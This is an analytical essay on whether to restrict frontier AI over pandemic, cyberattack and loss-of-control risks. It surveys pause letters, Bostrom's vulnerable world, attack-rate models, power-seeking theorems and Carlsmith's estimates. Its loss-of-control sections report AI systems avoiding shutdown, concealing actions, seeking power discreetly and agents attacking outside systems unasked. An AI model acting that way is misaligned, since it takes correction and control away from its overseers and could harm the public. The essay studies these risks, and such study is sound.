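# Should AI development be restricted because of engineered pandemics, attacks on the internet or loss of human control?

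## The argument for restriction and where it came from

Proposals to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how companies train, use or release AI models, by law or agreement. Supporters have given many reasons, including job losses and propaganda. Much of the argument now concerns three possible disasters: a pandemic that a few people engineer with AI's help, an attack that disables the internet and the services running on it, and AI systems that act on their own and that nobody can stop.

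The debate is mostly about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a letter, debug software and answer questions about virology, whereas an older program might only play chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems at the time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, also bases its definition on capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. These definitions are awkward for lawmakers because a law needs a clear threshold. A threshold based on computing power will in time cover models that no one considers advanced, and may miss efficient new ones that are.

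An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A person still has to act on a chatbot's dangerous answer, whereas an agent acts directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that people therefore have fewer chances to step in before an agent's failure does harm.

Developers try to prevent harm with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. These safeguards work best while the model stays on the developer's computers. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model (the weights are the numbers it learns in training). Its developer cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

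Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. A model may give a frightening answer and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have provided the same information. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the other resources. They can seldom do this directly for weapons, because the experiment might break the law or spread dangerous knowledge, so they often substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills.

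### Four premises

Advocates rarely lay the argument out step by step, but the case for restriction needs four claims:

1. AI will give people, or AI systems themselves, the ability to cause a disaster.
2. Someone, or some system, will use that ability.
3. Existing defences will not be enough to prevent the disaster or contain it.
4. A restriction would lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. A test in which a model answers hard questions about viruses is evidence about ability, not about how many people want to start a pandemic. Records of past terrorism are evidence about motive, but they may mislead about ability, since AI is supposed to change what people are able to do. The claim about restriction could also be wrong, either because developers elsewhere would ignore a limit and it would do nothing, or because it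 would work but do more harm than good. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he also writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would also harm people whom those cures could have helped.

None of the claims has to be certain. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI will confer the ability, even odds that anyone would then use it, and even odds that defences would then fail. The chance of disaster is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. Call that chance *p*, the size of the harm *H*, the share of the risk that a restriction removes *r*, and the cost of the restriction *C*. On a simple expected-value view, the restriction is worth having when

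*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm is $300 billion and a restriction halves the risk, the left side is about $19 billion. A long pause in AI development could plausibly cost more. If the harm is human extinction instead, the left side is enormous for almost any *p*, so the answer depends on whether *p* is an estimate or a guess.

Any estimate of the worst outcomes is still close to a guess. The World Internet Conference paper found that misuse, false information and failures of critical systems had already caused considerable harm, but that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe remained poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may mean waiting until the disaster has happened.

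### Three dangers

The worry about pandemics is that AI could let a few people do work that used to need a trained team. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit, notes that at least 15 countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. It argues that AI could give non-experts the designs and directions, and that once many people hold a powerful technology, one of them is enough to do great harm. In 2025 several leading developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the models would help. Experts who doubt the danger point out that an attacker would still need equipment, controlled materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. That ability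 depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. How much of it a model can supply is one of the main points in dispute.

The second worry is that AI will help people attack computer networks. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and the Center for AI Safety expects this to make attacks on infrastructure such as power grids easier to launch and harder to trace. The same ability is more useful for defence here than in biology, because software owners could find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues left open which side would gain more, and warned that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools. Restricting cyber capability could therefore increase the risk of attacks.

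Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the Center for AI Safety's account, developers train a system towards a measurable target that only roughly matches what they want. The system then pursues the target in ways they did not intend, and because it cannot reach the target once switched off, it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to hide what it is doing. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though they had only evidence published before December 2025. By September Amodei thought systems were close to having them. He cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group that was just as badly behaved might be able to take over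 the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast with no published calculation to support it, though he runs a company that builds such systems.

Amodei's scenario belongs to two of the dangers, since a system out of control could attack networks as well as any criminal could. Otherwise the three dangers differ in ways that matter for policy. An engineered pandemic and a deliberate attack on the internet both need a human attacker, so it helps to keep dangerous models away from such people, and open-weight release is a particular concern. Loss of control needs neither an attacker nor a release. It could begin inside the company that built the system, while staff are still testing it or using it for their own research. The dangers also differ in how easily people can recover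 from them. Engineers can usually rebuild a network, even if doing so is expensive, whereas a contagious pathogen keeps spreading without further action by its makers. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "loss of control" only for cases with no clear way to regain control.

### From risk reports to bans

People who agree that AI needs restricting may have very different things in mind. The main options, from mildest to strictest, are these:

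| Restriction | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk assessment | The developer publishes what could go wrong with a model and what it has done about it | Training, use and release all continue |
| Tests before release | The developer or an outside body measures dangerous abilities, and a bad result means more safeguards or no release | Training, and use inside the company |
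| Limits on internal use | The developer meets set conditions before its own staff put a new model to work | Training, and use once the developer has met the conditions |
| Speed limit | Companies or governments cap how fast capability may grow | Progress at the slower rate |
| Pause | Developers stop training models above some level for a time | Work on existing and weaker models |
| Ban | The law forbids a kind of model or a kind of use, with no end date | Everything outside the ban |

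Limits on internal use are meant for AI systems that cause trouble before release, which pre-release tests do little to prevent. The limits also apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Amodei's suggestions to Congress include one such limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

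Many proposals combine several of these options through a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which stricter rules begin. For example, a developer might only have to publish a risk assessment until its model passes a certain biology test, and then have to withhold the model. Alongside limits on the models themselves, the Center for AI Safety would have companies check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous systems, and would make developers legally liable for the harm their models do.

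The ABC News article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), by Kaitlyn Huamani and Kelvin Chan, describes how Amodei ranked possible deals between the United States and its rivals. He thought the strictest measure, a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Shared tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Countries that signed a narrow ban would give up little they want to keep, whereas a speed limit would restrict the very thing they are competing over.

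Company leaders now prefer the word "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### From the 2023 letters to 2026

The call for a pause reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, about a week earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories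 did not agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". By early May more than 27,000 people had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The letter's reasons only partly overlap with those of the present argument. It raised questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation, but not about engineered pandemics or attacks on networks. Its precedents for stopping a technology did include human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities.

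No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought six months far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, was among those who objected that the letter emphasised science fiction over the harms AI was already doing. Amodei has since objected on more practical grounds that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the case for slowing down became good only when models became capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers could learn from. A supporter of the letter could answer that the shared rules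 and audits it proposed did not depend on such models and would have been useful to have by 2026.

The Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety, followed on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the world's two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio. Because it was so short, people who agreed on little else could sign it. It didn't call for a pause or a law, or explain how extinction would come about, so a signature shows that the signer was concerned about the danger but not what they would restrict.

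By autumn 2026 some of the same executives were asking for limits themselves, after employees of AI companies published their own open letter in July. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Several company leaders renewed the call on 30 November.

Critics had suspected in 2023 that talk of extinction served the companies' interests. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made the charge again when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the rules would suit the firms they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can afford the fixed costs and startups cannot. This is a serious objection to particular rules, and it bears on what a restriction would cost and who would pay, but it doesn't address whether AI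 can help someone start a pandemic. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

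## The theory of misuse by individuals and small groups

Weapons that could kill millions of people have mostly belonged to states, because making them took rare materials, large facilities and many trained staff. The worry about misuse is that new technology will remove those requirements. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known general version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His version covers any technology and doesn't depend on AI.

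### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

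Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", is an imaginary history. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of their students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would already have hidden a supply. Bostrom expects that hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city.

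The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime in advance. No world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

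A technology that is destructive enough can be a black ball even if it is not very easy to use. Bostrom doubts that civilisation would be at risk from a small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build. But if the same team could make a pathogen in that time that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) names a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. The two views differ over whether simple and ungovernable "recipes for ruin" exist. To the objection that one would already have arisen in nature if they existed, Nielsen replies that natural processes are a random search,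 whereas someone who understands a subject can look for the dangerous cases. He adds that whether such recipes exist depends on accidents of history as well as on physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it. That makes it hard to settle the question for all technologies at once.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. Technologies build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This is a fair criticism, and Bostrom himself names synthetic biology as a likely source of danger. But publishing such a map would recreate Szilard's problem, because it would also help attackers find those technologies.

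### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He rejects halting all technological development because that would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Even if every possible technology is eventually developed, it is better to have a vaccine before the weapon it protects against.

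Most proposals to restrict frontier AI are of this narrower kind. They also have an advantage that Szilard's government lacked, because a developer that hasn't released its model's weights can still withdraw the dangerous help.

Bostrom expects little from efforts to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or thousands, and he treats each factor of ten in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers covers only three-tenths of one factor of ten, which is 5% to 10% of the range if it spans three to six factors of ten.

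The remaining options are policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what enough policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send police. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance matters because an attack could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens. Bostrom admits that such powers could help despots or lock in a bad world government, and he doesn't say whether they would be worth having. He argues for preparing them early because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. For now, he suggests smaller steps, such as background checks in some laboratories and tighter checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers.

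These remedies have drawn more criticism than the hypothesis has. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where uncritical security thinking can lead. They fear that a "global security elite" would act in humanity's name and serve already powerful states. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the wider danger that measures against a catastrophe do net harm. Ćirković worries that heavy surveillance could radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. His example is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whom the Cultural Revolution turns against humanity. This fictional case illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how common it would be. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is a bad idea as things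 stand.

The world could still be vulnerable even if all these objections are right. The objections are also much weaker against limits on a few AI companies than against camera surveillance of eight billion people, although a limit that had to cover every owner of a powerful computer would raise some of the same problems.

### How many attacks to expect

Bostrom doesn't estimate how often attacks would happen. The illustration below does, but its inputs are assumptions and nobody has measured them.

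*expected attacks a year = capable people × yearly chance that one of them tries × chance of success*

Suppose 30,000 people could make and release a pandemic pathogen, each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.0003 a year, or one in about 3,300 years. If AI raises the number of capable people to 3 million and nothing else changes, the expected number becomes 0.03 a year, or one in about 33 years. If attacks are independent and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years rises from 0.3% to about 26% (1 − *e*^(−0.3)).

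The increase is a hundredfold only if the newcomers are as skilled, as well supplied and as likely to attack as the original experts. The table varies one of these conditions at a time.

| Assumption | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 capable people | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| 3 million capable people, nothing else changed | 0.03 | 26% |
| The newcomers lack practical skill, and 1 in 1,000 of their attempts succeeds | 0.0006 | 0.6% |
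| Controls on materials stop nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded | 0.003 | 3% |
| People who want mass death are rarer, and one in a billion tries each year | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| The newcomers are ten times as likely to try as the experts | 0.3 | 95% |

So the same increase in the number of people with AI help could leave the risk almost unchanged or make an attack nearly certain. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) find in their research review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and that physical laboratory work remains a substantial barrier. If that barrier holds, the third row is closer to the truth than the second. They also warn against using a single figure for all attackers. A lone attacker gains information and help with troubleshooting but still has to do the work. An organised group can pool its skills,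 and an insider at a laboratory can get past checks that would stop an outsider. A serious estimate would therefore need a separate calculation for each kind of attacker, with the results added together.

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. A supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous one, no matter how much the customer has learned from an AI model. Many suppliers don't seem to screen well. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wants the law to require screening, as a supplement to safeguards on AI models.

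Before the current models existed, Sotos (2017) published a more alarming version of the calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. It assumes that a single success ends civilisation. If *E* people each have a yearly chance *P* of causing this, the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*). To estimate *E*, Sotos counted the people who had each written five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found roughly 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance a year. With 2,755 capable people, it would be 251 years.

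Those numbers are not forecasts, because they depend on an assumed value for *P* and on a civilisation-ending technique that nobody has yet described. Sotos also concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than write papers about genetics. The formula does show why the spread of ability matters so much, since ten times as many capable people means a tenth of the survival time.

### Is a rare motive enough?

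Very few people want to kill millions, and fewer still could do it. Amodei thinks the two groups barely overlap. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, whereas the "disturbed loner" who might want to do it lacks the skill and discipline. He fears that AI will give the loner the expert's ability. The last row of the table in the illustration shows this case, in which the newcomers are more dangerous than the experts they join.

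Some evidence suggests that motive and ability are not so neatly divided. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei grants that many terrorists are relatively well educated. If so, some people with the motive already have part of the ability, and AI would add less than he fears. But unskilled plotters may fail early and leave little trace, which would make known attackers look better educated than everyone who wanted to attack.

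Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons even if AI makes it possible. A pathogen might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work might also take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience. He replies that this is flimsy protection. Motives change, a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once", and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers do spend long periods preparing.

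He is right that rarity alone doesn't make anyone safe. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had both the wish to kill and considerable technical ability. But the expected wait for a single attack depends on the rate. At 0.0003 attacks a year it would average thousands of years, and at 0.03 it would be well within a lifetime. The existence of a few such people therefore shows that the risk is above zero, but not whether it is high enough this decade to justify a costly restriction. Averages can also mislead. Sotos points out that someone who learns the skill in order to use it is nearly certain to try, so a technology that shortens the training could matter most for the people with the worst intentions.

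The rate also affects how much it helps to reduce the number of would-be attackers. Halving that number lowers a ten-year risk of 26% to about 14%, and a risk of 95% to 77%. Bostrom's pessimism about changing motives fits a world where mass destruction is already easy. Before that point, screening laboratory staff or catching plotters early could remove a large part of the risk. Bostrom accepts that such screening would help while only a few specialists can use a new technique.

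### Repairing networks and protecting people

An attack's chance of success depends on the defender as well as the attacker. The offence-defence balance is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. It can differ greatly between fields, and AI could shift it in opposite directions in computer security and biology.

Attackers and defenders of computer networks can use the same model to find flaws, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Defenders can also check a program before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. The outcome therefore depends on who gets the tool first and how quickly owners install repairs.

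Suppose that after a repair is released, owners take 30 days to install it and attackers take 60 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The owners are protected in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 10 days and the owners still take 30, their machines are exposed for up to 20 days, even if the same AI helped to write the repair. Faster discovery alone may therefore favour attackers, but faster installation could reverse that. Giving defenders a new model some months before the public gives them a head start only if they use the time to make repairs and get them installed.

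The motive for network attacks is also much more common. Bostrom notes that hackers have disabled city services to extort money, and that others attack out of ideology or curiosity. He thinks far more people would attack networks than would use a nuclear weapon. Network attacks are therefore likely to be frequent but do less damage each, and defenders have to cope with a constant stream of them.

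A human population can't be protected with a software update, as computers can. According to Sotos, unless people already have a vaccine when a biological attack occurs, health authorities must detect the outbreak and identify the agent, and scientists must develop and test a remedy. Manufacturers may then have to make billions of doses, which others must distribute and administer before the disease takes hold. Governments also have to decide to act in time. Even then, a defence against one pathogen may not work against the next.

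Some defences don't require knowing the pathogen in advance. Amodei's list includes early-warning monitoring, better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, though he expects defence to remain harder than attack. Most of these take years to put in place. As with networks, it matters whether the defence or the attack comes first, but in biology the period is much longer. Sotos suggests comparing the time a defence would take with the time before the risk passes some small threshold. If 10,000 people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, the total risk in his model reaches 1% in about ten years. Slowing AI would lengthen that period if it kept the number of capable people down, and the extra years would help most if governments used them to build the defences.

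## The theory of AI systems escaping human control

Anyone who expects AI systems to take power from people has to explain why they would try, since a computer program has no grudge or ideology like those that drive people to plan mass murder. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in the early 1950s that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These advantages might explain how machines would become able to take control, but not why they would do it.

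The usual explanation now is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any final goal. If this idea is correct, a system could seek power even though nobody designed it to do so.

### From chess to power

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture from 2008, imagines a robot whose only goal is to play and win at chess. The robot can predict the effects of its actions and picks those that serve the goal best. Omohundro draws several conclusions:

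1. Once the robot is off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
3. Better software would help in every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.
4. Extra computers and energy would help too, so it has a reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it harms on the way.

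The same reasoning works for a robot that makes paperclips or looks for a cure for cancer.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent system might care only about counting grains of sand. If he is right, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and do it, though intelligent systems might still tend to have decent goals in practice. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

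Bostrom argues that the reason for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend into the future, so a system whose only goal was to produce its current answer would lack it. He adds that a program that can copy itself might allow the loss of one copy if another continued to pursue the same goal, and that a system might even change its own goals on purpose, for example to make a promise that others could trust.

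An agent also may not do everything that would help it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Omohundro's robot would do so because it cares only about chess. Much of the disagreement is about how closely real systems will resemble that robot.

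### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, such as positions in a maze, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state *s* as

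power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average runs over many possible sets of rewards. *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and the first factor stops the total from growing without limit.

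Power in this sense means having options. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state with no exit, such as shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can settle permanently either where it is or in one neighbouring state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

The theorems then compare choices by shuffling any set of rewards among the states in every possible way and counting how many shuffles favour each choice. If one choice leads to a copy of all the options that another offers, and perhaps to more, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. For example, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward might be able either to shut down or to settle in one of three other states. If the four rewards all differ, shutdown is best only when it has the highest one, which happens in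 a quarter of the shuffles. With 99 other states, it happens in one in a hundred. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leaves the player on a single "game over" screen. Most sets of rewards favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

This result answers the charge that only people who confuse machines with humans could expect machines to avoid shutdown. But it doesn't show that trained models will seek power. The proofs assume an optimal policy and an agent that can see the whole state of its world, though later theorems relax these assumptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. A harder problem is that developers try to choose good rewards, so a count of all possible rewards may reveal little about the few they would use. The rewards used in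 training also need not become the system's goal. They determine how training adjusts the model, which may end up pursuing a different goal or having no stable goal.

Turner and colleagues call the last step, from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from everyone else, a conjecture. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

Thorstad tests the counting argument by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the same argument most sets of rewards favour going there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. If a sensible agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull option, then counting states is a poor way to predict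 behaviour, and the original result about shutdown is much less convincing. I think the second answer is more plausible, because the number of states depends on how someone chooses to describe the world.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that the claim often fails to predict an agent's choice. Nobody can say which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. This might be true of a choice between a fortune and a scientific discovery. The claim predicts choices better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. So the theory may predict little about today's systems and more about much stronger ones, which nobody can yet observe.

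### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the whole argument into premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier premises are true. In this report, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
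| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
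| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. Both figures are subjective estimates. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

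One criticism is that this method produces low numbers almost automatically. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%. When people estimate a later premise, they may also fail to properly imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Someone who pictures a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage might think worse damage much more likely than someone who considers it from today's world. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy". The method also leaves out ways the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

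Carlsmith accepts the last point and would add a percentage point or two for it. He replies to the others that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, which biases the estimate upwards. He also restated the case with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the numbers to agree with one another. Splitting the argument into premises is more useful for finding where people disagree. If the first two of the original six premises are now certain and the other four keep their values, the total is about 10%. Anyone who arrives at a much higher or lower figure has to disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems, or about whether people would contain the failures.

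### Can training set a system's goals?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think the chance of disaster is far higher. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but they can't tell from those numbers what the system will aim for. Training for success at hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals persistently, but it doesn't determine which goals, because many would produce the same good behaviour during training.

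Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped them survive. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let people satisfy the old desires without leaving more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman system to acquire preferences that are just as indirectly related to what it was trained for, and to satisfy them in ways that leave no room for people. They add that developers would have to succeed the first time, because methods that work on weak systems would get their first real test on a system strong enough to overpower humanity, when a failure could no longer be corrected.

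Small experiments show the basic mechanism, in which a program learns to pursue something other than what its designers intended. Thorstad describes a program that learned to open chests with keys but, when keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Researchers wanted another program to stack a red block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's top surface. It learned to stand the red block on its end instead. Correcting such behaviour can have side effects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if trainers punish the power-seeking they notice, they could reward a system for seeking power discreetly.

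Thorstad doubts that errors of this kind would become catastrophic. His examples involve very simple programs, whereas language models have learned a lot about human morality. He asked the OpenAI model GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do with real power, because a system can identify what people value without acting on it.

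The evolution analogy also has limits. As Carlsmith notes, people can steer many parts of the process that produces AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. Developers can test a system, change its training and try again. Natural selection, unlike developers, had no intentions that humans could frustrate. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good case that training doesn't guarantee a system will have the goals its developers intend. But to be nearly certain of disaster, they must also show that its goals will differ from the intended ones by enough to be fatal and that no test will reveal this in time, and the analogy can't show that. If they are right, safety tests on finished models would come too late, and only halting development before the models are finished would help.

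### Systems that people cannot understand

OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) gives human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The concern is that people might be unable to control even a well-aligned system, one whose goals match what they want, if they could not understand it.

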